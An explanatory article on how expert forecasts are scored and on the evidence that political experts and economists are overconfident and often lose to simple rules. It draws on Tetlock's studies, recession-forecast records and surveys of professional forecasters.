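# Overconfidence and poor track records among expert forecasters and market pundits: the evidence and its explanations

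## How forecasts are scored, and what they are scored against

Governments, investors, newspapers and gamblers rely on predictions from experts such as intelligence analysts, political scientists, economists, market strategists and sports tipsters. For decades researchers have compared such predictions with what happened, and they have repeatedly found that experts are more confident than their results justify. Experts also often do worse than rules that use almost no information, such as predicting that next year will look like this one. In the best-known study, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, political experts did worse than simple extrapolation of the recent past and trailed statistical models by a wider margin, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*.

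It is strange for an expert to lose to a simple rule, because the expert has all the information the rule uses and more. An economist forecasting inflation knows last year's figure and could publish it again as her forecast. If she does worse than this "no change" rule over many years, her adjustments to last year's figure made her forecasts less accurate on average. How often experts lose to such rules, and how much it matters, depends on how forecasts are scored.

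### A date, an outcome and a number

In November 2010, 23 economists, academics and money managers wrote to Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, to warn that the Fed's bond-buying risked "currency debasement and inflation". Four years later inflation was low and unemployment had fallen from 9.8% to 6.1%. For Bloomberg's *Fed Critics Say '10 Letter Warning Inflation Still Right* (2014), reporters interviewed nine of the signatories, and everyone who commented stood by the letter. The historian Niall Ferguson pointed to the word "risk" and "the absence of a date". Jim Grant, who publishes a newsletter on interest rates, said there was plenty of inflation on Wall Street, if not at the checkout counter. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, said, "The clever thing forecasters do is never give a number and a date." He then predicted that core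 inflation would go above 2% but said he did not know when.

A forecast should include a date, an agreed measure and a probability. If it has no date, a prediction that has failed so far could still come true later, and if it has no agreed measure, its author can choose one afterwards. It needs a probability because a "risk" that never materialises may still have been a risk.

People interpret verbal probabilities differently even when they are trying to be clear. In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the wording, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, while officials at the State Department had understood the odds to be much lower. Kent then asked his fellow board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant.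 He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. A CIA table of how readers interpret such expressions lists "serious possibility" among those with no consensus. Only about half of the analysts, and slightly more of the policy officials, chose odds within ten points of their group's most common answer.

Expressing forecasts in words also loses information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues coarsened 888,328 numerical geopolitical forecasts to match common verbal expressions, which consistently made them less accurate.

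Few publishers of predictions check how they turned out. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) found no company or public body that publishes lists of emerging scientific fields and reports how its earlier lists turned out. The paper proposes fixing the date, the pool of candidates, the rule for what counts as a hit, and a comparison with chance before anyone can know the result. The comparison with chance is needed because a list of fields that grew does not show skill if most fields grew anyway.

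### The Brier score, calibration and discrimination

Forecasts that give a probability and a deadline are usually graded by their Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over all the forecasts, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time scores 1.

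Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was writing for weather forecasters, and he added up the squares for "rain" and "no rain" separately. His own figures therefore run from 0 to 2, double the ones below. He wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by "playing the system", and a line of algebra shows why this one works. Suppose an event has a true probability *p* and the forecaster states *q*. The expected score is

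*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right, but the second is a penalty for misstatement that is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Because the gap is squared, large exaggerations are penalized far more than small ones. When the true probability is 50%, the penalty is 0.16 for a forecast of 90% and 0.01 for a forecast of 60%. Brier wrote that anyone who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

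Suppose three of ten events happen. A forecaster who knows only that such events happen three times in ten says 30% every time and scores 0.21. A pundit studies the cases and makes more confident forecasts, giving 90% to four events, of which two happen, and 10% to the other six, of which one happens. The pundit is badly wrong on three events, each of which adds 0.81, and nearly right on seven, each of which adds 0.01. The total is 2.5, so the pundit's average score is 0.25.

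| Forecasts for the ten events | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% for every event | 0.25 |
| 30% for every event | 0.21 |
| The pundit: 90% for four events, 10% for six | 0.25 |
| The pundit's same two groups, at 50% and 17% | 0.183 |

Despite all that study, the pundit scores the same as someone who answers 50% to every question. The pundit's sorting was still informative, because events in the "likely" group happened half the time and those in the "unlikely" group one time in six. Had the pundit kept the same two groups but forecast 50% for the first and 17% for the second, the score would have been 0.183, comfortably better than the 0.21 from always forecasting the base rate. The base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past.

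Two separate qualities are at work here. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the events a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% happen. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, set out the standard way to separate them:

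Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination.

Uncertainty, here 0.21, is the score of someone who always states the base rate. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* points out that the other two terms are also differences between scores. Miscalibration is the pundit's actual score minus the corrected one (0.25 less 0.183, or 0.067). Discrimination is the base-rate score minus the corrected one (0.21 less 0.183, or 0.027). Overconfidence therefore worsened the pundit's score by two and a half times as much as knowledge improved it, and almost all of the damage came from the four bold calls. With less extreme forecasts of 70% and 20%, the pundit would have scored 0.20 and beaten the base rate.

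Calibration on its own is easy to achieve. A forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated if 30% of the events happen, but cannot tell one event from another. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) makes the general point that reliable forecasts are easy to produce if they need not be informative. Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor discrimination. Zhu and Ebert, writing for weather forecasters, explain that statistical correction after the fact can always restore calibration but cannot add discrimination. Someone with a long enough record of a pundit's calls could learn to read "90%" as "50%" and profit from them.

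The record has to be long, because one outcome can change the verdict on a short one. If one more of the pundit's four bold calls had come true, the pundit would have scored 0.17 against a base-rate score of 0.24 and looked skilled. The base rate in this example also relies on hindsight, since nobody knew beforehand that exactly three of the ten events would happen. Brier allowed for this in his own ten rain forecasts, three of which preceded rain. A forecaster who had guessed 20% each time from past weather would have scored 0.22 on the modern scale, slightly worse than the 0.21 for guessing 30% but still better than the pundit.

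Brier reported a series of 85 rain forecasts. Rain followed only half of the forecasts that put its chance at 80% or more, and 7% of those that put it below 20%. The forecasters could tell wet periods from dry ones, but Brier remarked that they needed to adjust their probability scale.

Many experts publish a single figure, such as growth of 2.1%, instead of a probability. Researchers measure the size of the misses, often squared and averaged in the same way, and divide the result by that of a simple rule. A ratio above one means the rule did better.

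### From equal chances to market prices

A Brier score means little by itself. If one event in a hundred happens, a forecaster who says 1% every time scores about 0.01 while adding nothing to the base rate. A score of 0.20 would be very good on questions that are nearly coin tosses. So researchers compare the forecaster with a baseline, a simple rule that an expert should beat. The table lists the common baselines roughly from weakest to strongest, with each one's forecast of whether inflation will be above 3% a year from now.

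| Baseline | Its forecast |
|---|---|
| Equal chances | 50% |
| No change | Yes if inflation is above 3% today, otherwise no |
| Base rate | The share of past years with inflation above 3% |
| Trend extrapolation | Wherever the line through recent years leads |
| Statistical model | The output of an equation fitted to past inflation, unemployment and so on |
| Consensus forecast | The average or median of many forecasters' predictions |
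| Market price | 40%, if a contract that pays $1 for a "yes" trades at 40 cents |

The order is only a rule of thumb. For a series that wanders without direction, "no change" will usually beat a trend line, because the trend was an accident. Base rates require a class of similar events, which is not always available. Merkle and Hartman worked with a four-year tournament, sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, whose questions ranged from elections to disease counts to stock indices. A single base rate across such a mixture is meaningless. One solution is to use the consensus on each question as the baseline. The crowd also does well on easy questions, so a forecaster gains little by picking them.

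Forecasting less accurately than a "no change" rule is a serious failing. The rule uses one public fact, the current value, which the expert also had, and whatever the expert added made the forecast worse. Losing to a market price is much less damning. Traders who think a price is wrong can profit by trading on that view, which moves the price. The price therefore reflects what many informed people know, quite possibly including the expert's own published opinion. To beat it, the expert must know something that the rest of the market has missed or misjudged.

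*Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that prices in heavily traded markets on Polymarket, an online prediction exchange, are already close to calibrated, and that forecasters could improve on their Brier scores by only about 0.01 to 0.03. Gains that small are hard to tell from luck. Suppose a forecaster rightly differs from the market by ten percentage points on every question, and all the events are near even odds. She gains 0.01 per question on average, but chance moves the result on each question by about 0.1 in either direction. She would need some 400 questions to distinguish her advantage clearly from luck. Trailing a liquid market over thirty questions is therefore very weak evidence about an expert's skill.

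Market prices can be biased. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their goals. Prices are most reliable when many traders have money at stake and don't particularly want one outcome.

### Three meanings of overconfidence

The pundit was overconfident, but psychologists have used "overconfidence" to mean three different things. Moore and Healy distinguished them in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008).

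Overestimation is thinking that one performed better than one did. In *Overconfident about overconfidence*, Collins reports that professional golfers typically believe they sink about 75% of six-foot putts, when the true figure is nearer 55%.

Overplacement is mistakenly thinking that one is better than others. A student overplaces herself if she guesses that she came top of the class when half the class beat her. The usual example, that 93% of American drivers rate themselves above average, is less clear because a few terrible drivers could put most of the others above the average. Similarly, over 99% of people have more legs than average, an observation quoted in *The three faces of overconfidence* (Collins, 2018).

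Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's estimate is right, and it shows up as ranges that are too narrow or probabilities that are too extreme. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2010), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, asked US finance chiefs every quarter for ten years to forecast the stock market's return over the coming year and to give a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. Across more than 13,300 forecasts, the ranges contained the result 36% of the time. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while a range covering the middle 80% of past one-year returns would have been about 42 points wide.

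These three errors do not always occur together. Moore and Healy gave 82 participants 18 short trivia quizzes and asked them to estimate their own scores and those of another participant. On hard quizzes, people overestimated their scores by 0.79 points out of ten, yet believed they had done worse than others. On easy quizzes, they underestimated their scores and believed they had done better than others. Moore and Healy propose that people have imperfect information about themselves and worse information about everyone else, so both estimates fall between the actual score and what they expected beforehand, with the estimate for others closer to that expectation.

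Only overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty. Ranges that should have contained the true score 90% of the time contained it 73% of the time. When participants gave their ranges before seeing the quiz, as a forecaster must, the figure was 55%. The results also depend on how the question is asked. In Moore and Schatz (2020), *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, people guessed strangers' weights from photographs. They were on average 66% confident of being within ten pounds, but were right 36% of the time. A second group gave ranges meant to contain the answer half the time, and these contained it about two thirds of the time, so they were too wide.

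Overprecision is the kind of overconfidence that matters most for forecasters, because it turns a pundit's useful 50% forecast into a harmful 90% one. For yes-or-no events, it also amounts to overestimation, because a forecaster who is too sure of each call overestimates how many will prove correct.

### Four explanations

Four explanations could account for why someone with real knowledge would forecast as the pundit did. The judgment explanation is that experts combine their evidence inconsistently from case to case and then trust their conclusions too much. The environment explanation is that many of the events are barely predictable, and feedback comes too late or is too vague for anyone to learn that "90%" should have been "50%". The incentive explanation is that the pundit may know the odds are even, but audiences and employers reward things other than accuracy. The measurement explanation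 is that much of the apparent failure comes from how researchers choose, score and compare forecasts. For instance, the economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had left out the questions on which experts solidly agree, and some psychologists regard part of measured overconfidence as a statistical artefact.

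## The record of political experts

Tetlock collected forecasts from 1984 to 2003 and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). There were 284 experts, according to his summary on a University of Pennsylvania page, *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*. They included government officials, professors and journalists, and their politics ranged from Marxist to libertarian. All had jobs that involved "commenting or offering advice on political and economic trends" (quoted from the book in Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). According to Collins, they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience in their field.

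Each question offered three possible outcomes, usually no change, more of something or less of it. For example, a government could keep its strength at the next election, gain or lose, and growth could come in below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. The expert rated each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10, so ratings of 6, 3 and 1 meant chances of 60%, 30% and 10%. Most questions looked one, three or five years ahead. Tetlock also ran a few small exercises with horizons of up to 100 years, and nobody can fully score the last of them until 2097. Experts answered questions both inside and outside their own fields.

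Tetlock gives the total as 28,000 predictions, but other accounts, including Tschoegl and Armstrong's, give 82,361. The larger number almost certainly counts each of the three probabilities separately, since a third of 82,361 is about 27,450. Counting all three does not triple the evidence, because the third probability follows from the other two. Even 28,000 overstates the evidence somewhat. Many experts answered the same questions, so one surprise, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union, could make many forecasts wrong at once.

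### Experts against simple rules

The weakest baseline in the study gave every outcome a 33% chance. In *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It*, Tetlock and Gardner explain that the dart-throwing chimpanzee, the best-known image from this research, was a metaphor for a baseline. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that the average expert was only slightly more accurate than the chimp, and slightly less accurate than rules that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat both the experts and the simple rules. Collins identifies these models as "generalised autoregressive distributed lag" equations, which predict a figure from its own past values and those of related figures.

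Such models suit some questions better than others. In *Book review*, Bayesian Investor (2006) asked how Tetlock could have built a numerical series for something like the end of apartheid, though inflation poses no such difficulty. The experts' losses to simpler rules are harder to explain away. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) recall that experts had trouble beating base rates for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Someone who knew only how often a country's leaders had fallen in the past would have predicted changes of leader about as well as the experts did.

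Many readers drew the harsher conclusion that experts are no better than chimps. Tetlock and colleagues reject this and complain that reviewers "often exaggerated how poorly experts performed". The average expert did slightly better than they would have by giving every outcome the same probability.

Assigning equal chances to all three outcomes is also harder to beat than the joke implies, because a forecaster who never says more than 33% never makes a very large error. Suppose that "no change" happens half the time and that "more" and "less" each happen a quarter of the time. The table shows the Brier scores, averaged across the three outcomes, that three ways of answering would earn over many such questions.

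| Chances given to no change, more and less | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% (the true rates) | 0.208 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% (equal chances) | 0.222 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.253 |

In this example, a forecaster who gives "no change" an 80% chance has correctly picked the most likely outcome but still scores worse than the chimp, which gives every outcome an equal chance. The same is true of anyone who puts "no change" above 67%.

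Tetlock used Berkeley undergraduates as unsophisticated forecasters, and they did far worse than the experts. Since the experts only just beat giving every outcome an equal chance, the students would have done better to write 33% every time. Collins complains that commentary on the book rarely mentions the students. The study supports replacing an expert's guess with a base rate or a statistical model, but not with public opinion or the guess of someone who has barely followed the subject.

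Caplan's objection that Tetlock left out the easy questions does not touch the comparison with extrapolation, because the simple rules faced the same questions.

### Specialists and outsiders

The students' failure shows that some knowledge is necessary, but additional knowledge improved forecasts very little. Specialists forecasting in their own field struggled to do better than experts from other fields. Gardner and Tetlock think that political and economic forecasts stop improving much once the forecaster knows about as much as an attentive reader of *The Economist*. They describe the further benefit of doctorates, professorships and Nobel Prizes as "disconcertingly close to zero".

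Expertise did make people more confident. Bayesian Investor quotes the book's conclusion that, past a minimum, knowledge of a subject "translates less into forecasting accuracy than it does into overconfidence". This is a problem for people who buy forecasts, because they would naturally take a specialist's greater certainty as a sign of greater insight.

Specialists and generalists alike became less accurate as they forecast further ahead, and how quickly their accuracy fell depended on the region, the period and the kind of event. The main study covered forecasts up to five years ahead, so it could not show that longer forecasts are futile. Tetlock has since scored a small set of forecasts made 5 to 25 years ahead.

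### Events called impossible or certain

Some of the clearest evidence of overconfidence comes from the forecasts experts were most certain about. About 15% of the events they said had little or no chance of happening did occur, and about 27% of their "sure things" did not, according to a review in Iowa City Public Library's catalogue entry for *Superforecasting*, the 2015 book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner.

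If "sure" means 100%, forecasters who were sure of events that happened 73% of the time had an average Brier score of 0.27. Saying 73% would have scored 0.20, and the chimp's 33% would have scored 0.35, so these calls were overconfident but still better than the chimp's. If "impossible" means 0%, those calls scored 0.15, barely better than the 0.16 for equal chances.

The experts' certainty was informative, since events they called certain were more than twice as likely to happen as one of three equally likely outcomes. Some of this success required no special insight, because a stable government will often still be in place a year later. Still, the size of the error is striking, because the experts claimed to have no doubt about these forecasts. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock called overconfidence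 the study's major finding. This overconfidence was overprecision, as described in the previous section.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

The averages hide a large difference between two kinds of expert. Tetlock took their names from a line of Greek verse quoted in an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin: the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Tetlock's hedgehogs explain everything through one favourite theory, while his foxes draw on many ideas, expect them to conflict and are readier to admit a mistake.

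Tetlock used questionnaires to place people on this scale. In a part of the research published early, in 1998, experts rated on a nine-point scale how far they agreed with statements such as "I dislike questions that can be answered in many different ways". People who agree with that statement want firm answers, a trait psychologists call need for closure. Tetlock combined these ratings with a second measure, based on a short written reply to the question of whether the 20th century had to be so violent. Two raters, who did not know who had written each reply, gave low marks to replies that listed only causes pushing in one direction and higher marks to those that weighed opposing causes. The two measures largely agreed. Neither depended on how accurate anyone's forecasts were, so an expert could be labelled a "fox" without having forecast well.

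Gardner and Tetlock write that hedgehogs lost "rather soundly" to assigning equal chances to every outcome. Foxes beat equal chances and sometimes extrapolation, although not by a wide margin. Foxes were better at both calibration and discrimination, so they were not merely more cautious. Political ideology, qualifications and access to classified information did not separate the better forecasters from the worse. Foxes and hedgehogs overlapped, however, so the label is a poor guide to any one individual.

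Hedgehogs did worst on long-term forecasts within their own field, where they knew most. Gardner and Tetlock report that when hedgehogs explained their forecasts, they built up momentum towards a conclusion and were likelier to say "moreover" than "however". More knowledge may give someone who reasons like this more arguments for the same conclusion, and a longer horizon leaves more time for something the theory ignores to intervene. Hedgehogs also predicted too much change, as LeCompte notes in *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book. This reduces accuracy because the status quo usually lasts.

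The two groups also differed in how they reacted to surprises. Tetlock compared how far experts changed their minds with how far Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, said they should. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of her theory of a regime. She thinks a crackdown is 70% likely if the theory is right and 20% likely if it is wrong, and then no crackdown comes. Bayes' rule says her confidence in the theory should drop to 60%:

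(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.6.

Collins reports that foxes moved on average about 59% of the prescribed distance and hedgehogs 19%. In this example, a typical fox would end up about 68% sure of the theory and a typical hedgehog about 76%. In some exercises, hedgehogs moved the wrong way, becoming more confident after a surprise. Neither group was good at the first step, asking how likely the event would be if their own theory were false. The experts nearly always assumed they were right when working out the odds.

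Hedgehogs were much more accurate as a group than individually. The average of their forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes'. The foxes' average beat about 70% of individual foxes, but the hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs. The hedgehogs' mistakes were large but went in different directions, so averaging cancelled many of them out.

Tschoegl and Armstrong think this helps explain why anyone still listens to hedgehogs. Tschoegl spent six years in Tokyo forecasting Japan's economy for a Swiss bank, and he noticed that the fund managers who read his work also read several of his competitors, because they wanted a sense of the range of possible outcomes as well as a best guess. Tschoegl and Armstrong suggest talking to four foxes, one pessimistic hedgehog and one optimistic hedgehog, and averaging all six forecasts. This is sensible advice for a client who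 can find hedgehogs on both sides, but it is of little use to a television viewer who hears only one.

Foxes overestimated probabilities more than the average expert did when they considered detailed scenarios. Around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up. He then split the question into many scenarios, with different election results, referendum results and economic conditions, and asked for the probability of each. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to 1.58 on average and to 2.09 for the foxes. People who readily imagine how something could happen can evidently find too many outcomes plausible. When the experts then adjusted their numbers to add up to 1, the foxes did not return to their original forecasts, and their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs. Organizations that have their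 staff imagine scenarios to improve forecasts may therefore make them worse.

### Fame and accuracy

Experts with the highest media profiles tended to be less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. Tetlock links this to thinking style. In the book's first chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, he argues that the media value tenacity in ideological combat, nearly the opposite of the habits associated with good forecasts. Two hedgehogs who disagree make lively television, whereas a debate between two foxes, Tschoegl and Armstrong write, would dissolve into "a miasma of nuance".

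The link between fame and inaccuracy is a correlation. Producers may pick people who already speak with certainty, or experts may grow more certain once audiences reward them for it. Either way, viewers have some reason to treat an expert's fame as evidence of inaccuracy.

### "I was almost right"

When events went against them, many experts did not accept that they had been wrong. Some said their prediction had almost come true. Experts who forecast in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian said that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had nearly succeeded. Some who had expected white minority rule to continue in South Africa said that only two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela, had prevented it. Others said they were wrong only about timing and would eventually be proved right. Others said they had made "the right mistake", because it was safer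 to exaggerate a danger than to miss it. Tetlock heard the same defences from supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq when nobody found the weapons they had predicted.

These excuses have some merit. Some failed coups come close, and a forecaster who overstates the risk of a war may do less harm than one who understates it. Tetlock therefore tested the excuses by rescoring the forecasts to allow for near misses and for errors on the side of caution. For example, if an expert was certain that a coup would succeed and it narrowly failed, scoring the outcome as partly true, at 0.3 instead of 0, cuts the penalty from 1 to 0.49. Collins reports that none of the adjustments closed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes.

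Even with rescoring, the timing excuse could apply to at most a few hedgehogs. They held many different ideologies and expected history to move in incompatible directions, so most of them could not be right in the long run. They also did especially badly on the longer forecasts, where waiting should have helped them. The study's five-year limit leaves a little room for the excuse, since a trend could take decades to prevail.

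Almost none of the experts who excused their own failed forecasts as near misses applied the same reasoning to their rivals' successes. If the Soviet coup nearly succeeded, for instance, then experts who had correctly predicted reform were nearly wrong. By contrast, when Tetlock asked experts about the past, those committed to a theory of history resisted suggestions that events could easily have gone against it. For example, theorists who believed that other states always combine against one that grows too powerful, so that Hitler was bound to fail, tended to reject the idea that Germany could have won the Battle of Britain by continuing to bomb British airfields. Experts with a high need for closure were the most likely to defend their views in this way.

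The more confident experts had been in a failed forecast, the more defences they offered, and those who defended themselves hardest tended not to lower their confidence afterwards. Many experts also recalled giving higher probabilities to what happened than they actually had, a mistake that foxes made less often.

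## The record of economists

Economists are easier to grade than political experts because they usually forecast a number for a stated period, such as 2.1% growth in 2026, and government statisticians later publish the actual figure. Grading them means checking both how far their forecasts are from the outcomes and whether they know how large their errors are likely to be. An economist who is usually one point out on growth but promises to be within half a point is overconfident, while one who is often two points out and warns clients to expect that is less accurate but not overconfident.

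### Recessions a year ahead

Economists have seldom predicted recessions. Prakash Loungani of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) compared private growth forecasts with outcomes from 1989 to 1998, and concluded in *How Accurate Are Private Sector Forecasts* (2001) that the "record of failure to predict recessions is virtually unblemished". He and Bharat Trehan, writing for the San Francisco Fed (2002), counted 72 cases across 63 countries in which a country's output fell for the year. In 70 of them, the consensus forecast in April of the previous year was for growth. The exceptions were Russia and Ukraine in 1996.

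An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) extended the count to 2014 in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* They studied 1,306 cases, each one country in one year, and output fell in 153 of them (12%). They checked both the IMF's forecasts and the private consensus for missed recessions and false alarms.

| Date of forecast | Recessions foreseen by the consensus (of 153) | False alarms by the consensus | Recessions foreseen by the IMF (of 153) | False alarms by the IMF |
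|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 17 | 11 |
| April of the year itself | 84 | 27 | 81 | 24 |
| October of the year itself | 118 | 33 | 113 | 27 |

The errors were also large. In April of the year before a recession, the consensus forecast was too high by 5.9 percentage points on average. A year later, with the recession under way in many countries, it was still 2 points too high.

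The consensus forecast from the previous April was no better than the base rate at predicting whether output would fall. It was right in 1,150 of the 1,306 cases, while predicting growth every time would have been right in 1,153. Economists' few warnings were still informative, since five of the 13 came true, about three times the rate at which output fell overall.

An economist can fail to forecast a recession without being overconfident. Suppose she sees a 30% chance that output will fall by 2% and a 70% chance that it will grow by 3%. Her average expectation is growth of 1.5%, and if she publishes only that figure, readers will not know that she saw a 30% chance of a fall.

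The way forecasters revise their figures is better evidence of a fault. If they used everything they knew, each revision would reflect only new information, and nobody could predict the next revision from the last. An and colleagues found that a one-point cut between October and April typically preceded a further cut of about a third of a point by the following October. In recession years this pattern faded because forecasters revised faster, though still not fast enough. Halperin and Mazlish, using survey averages from 89 countries, also found that forecasters revise too little when the outcome is a year away or less, but too much when it is at least two years away.

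Forecasters predict recoveries much better than recessions. Loungani and Trehan found that in 26 industrialized countries, the consensus growth forecast made in April for the following year was about 3.5 percentage points too high when that year brought a recession, but within about 0.1 points when it brought a recovery. Forecasters assume that a recession will end within a year, and it usually does. In Britain, however, the recession of 1991 continued into 1992, and forecasters expected 1992 to be a normal year until the middle of that year.

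The IMF's errors closely matched those of private forecasters, with a correlation above 0.9. Bank economists may fear upsetting clients by predicting a slump, but the IMF has no such clients, so this fear is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The IMF did even worse across a wider set of countries. Andrew Brigden of Fathom Consulting counted 469 downturns since 1988, of which the IMF had predicted four by the spring of the year before. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported that three of the four were in Equatorial Guinea, Papua New Guinea and Nauru.

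Economists can also be too gloomy. In September 2009, with the financial crisis fresh in their minds, they expected recessions in eight countries for 2010. They were right about three, according to a column on the economics site VoxEU.

### The American recession of 2023

The best-known recent false alarm came in 2022. The Federal Reserve was raising interest rates at the fastest pace in four decades, and rapid increases had often preceded recessions. That October, economists surveyed by *The Wall Street Journal* put the chance of a US recession within twelve months at 63% on average. No recession came, and output grew by nearly 3% in 2023.

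A single miss at 63% is weak evidence about calibration, because a well-calibrated forecaster who gives that figure will be wrong 37% of the time. It still scored much worse than a forecast of the 12% base rate in An and colleagues' data would have, with a Brier score of 0.40 against 0.01.

The year before, economists had worried too little about inflation, which most forecasters and central bankers expected to fade by itself. "The good ship Transitory was a crowded one," Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chairman, said later. *Can economists get anything right?* accepts that economists made this mistake, but rejects the criticism that the consensus then became too pessimistic about bringing inflation down without a big rise in unemployment.

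### Simple rules, models and people

Simple rules have done better against economists' models than against economists' own forecasts. In 1983 Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff tested the leading models of exchange rates on the dollar's value up to a year ahead. They gave the models the actual later values of inputs such as interest rates, which no forecaster could have known. Predicting that the exchange rate would not change still worked as well as any of the models. Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian (2001) ran a similar test for US inflation, which economists commonly predicted from unemployment. Over the previous 15 years, those forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that inflation over the next year would equal inflation over the past year.

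Economists' judgment can still be useful, since people often forecast inflation better than statistical models do. Ang, Bekaert and Wei (2007) found this for surveys of forecasters and consumers. Faust and Wright (2013) found the same for professional surveys and for the forecasts of the Fed's staff, and the staff's forecasts were often better by a wide margin.

The professionals' advantage seems to come mostly from knowing current conditions. Much of the evidence comes from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of US economists that began in 1968 and is now run by the Philadelphia Fed. *Predicting Inflation* (2010) compared these economists with a no-change rule. The economists were clearly better for the current quarter, when they could already see petrol prices and monthly data, but the rule did about as well for later quarters. Faust and Wright found that a smooth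 path from the survey's estimate of current inflation to its long-run forecast could nearly match the survey's forecasts, so the economists' detailed views about the quarters in between added very little.

Professionals do know more than the public. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) compared their one-year inflation forecasts with those of households in the University of Michigan's survey. The two groups were similarly calibrated, but the professionals were better at discrimination, and the test could not rule out that the households had no discrimination. Tetlock's political experts also did far better than students.

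### The Fed's projections

The members of the Fed's interest-rate committee publish their own inflation projections, separate from the staff's forecasts. In *Why the Fed’s Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless*, an August article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Steil and Schuster (2026) say that these projections are systematically less accurate than private forecasts and contain almost no information beyond a year. The article gives evidence only for the second claim, a chart in which the committee's median projection for two and three years ahead is almost always 2%, the Fed's target. Steil and Schuster therefore read the projection as a statement of what policymakers want.

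Private forecasters do something similar. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the median forecast for core inflation, which excludes food and energy, was 3.3% for 2026, 2.4% for 2027 and 2.2% for 2028. Predicting a return to target is reasonable when a central bank is trying to achieve it, and like a base rate, that prediction may be hard to beat. But a committee that makes the same prediction every year gives no warning of the years when inflation will not return to target.

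### Growth and inflation since the tariffs of 2025

President Trump's tariffs tested forecasters in 2025. Respondents to the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2025 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2025) cut their forecast of growth for the year from 2.4% to 1.4%. In June, economists in the bank's *Livingston Survey* (2025) expected growth at an annual rate of only 0.9% in the second half of the year.

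The economy grew faster than professional forecasters expected in the second and third quarters of 2025. For the second quarter they expected growth at an annual rate of 1.5%, and the first official estimate was 3%. The New York Times' *U.S. Economy Slowed in First Half of 2025 as Tariffs Scrambled Data* (2025) explains that swings in trade and inventories had inflated that figure, just as they had depressed the first quarter's, when output shrank. The third-quarter error is harder to excuse. Forecasters expected 1.3%, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2025 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2025), and growth was 4.4%, according to The Capital Spectator's *US Growth Expected To Moderate In Next Week’s Q4 GDP Report*. Because these are annual rates, the three-point miss amounts to about 0.8% of the quarter's output. That is still a large error for a quarter that was already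 half over when the forecasters replied.

Inflation in 2026 has been higher than forecasters first expected. In the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), forecasters substantially raised the probability that core inflation would be between 2.0% and 2.4% for the year. Two surveys later, their median forecast for core inflation was 3.3%.

The consensus did better on growth in 2026. In August, Chinn (2026) found in *Waiting for the Troika Mid-Session Review Forecast* that reported output was following the average forecast from an April survey of economists. The White House had forecast faster growth, and its chief economic adviser had predicted 5% for 2027.

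By December, macroeconomists' most common answer to when the next US recession would start was 2029 or later, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). The base rate would suggest the same answer. If recessions occur in 12% of years, the chance of having none in 2027 or 2028 is about 77%.

### Asking economists for probabilities

The Survey of Professional Forecasters also asks its members how sure they are. The form divides the possible outcomes into ranges, currently 11 for output growth and 10 for core inflation, and each economist assigns a probability to each range. In May 2024, the forecasters gave an average probability of 40% that core inflation that year would be between 2.5% and 2.9%.

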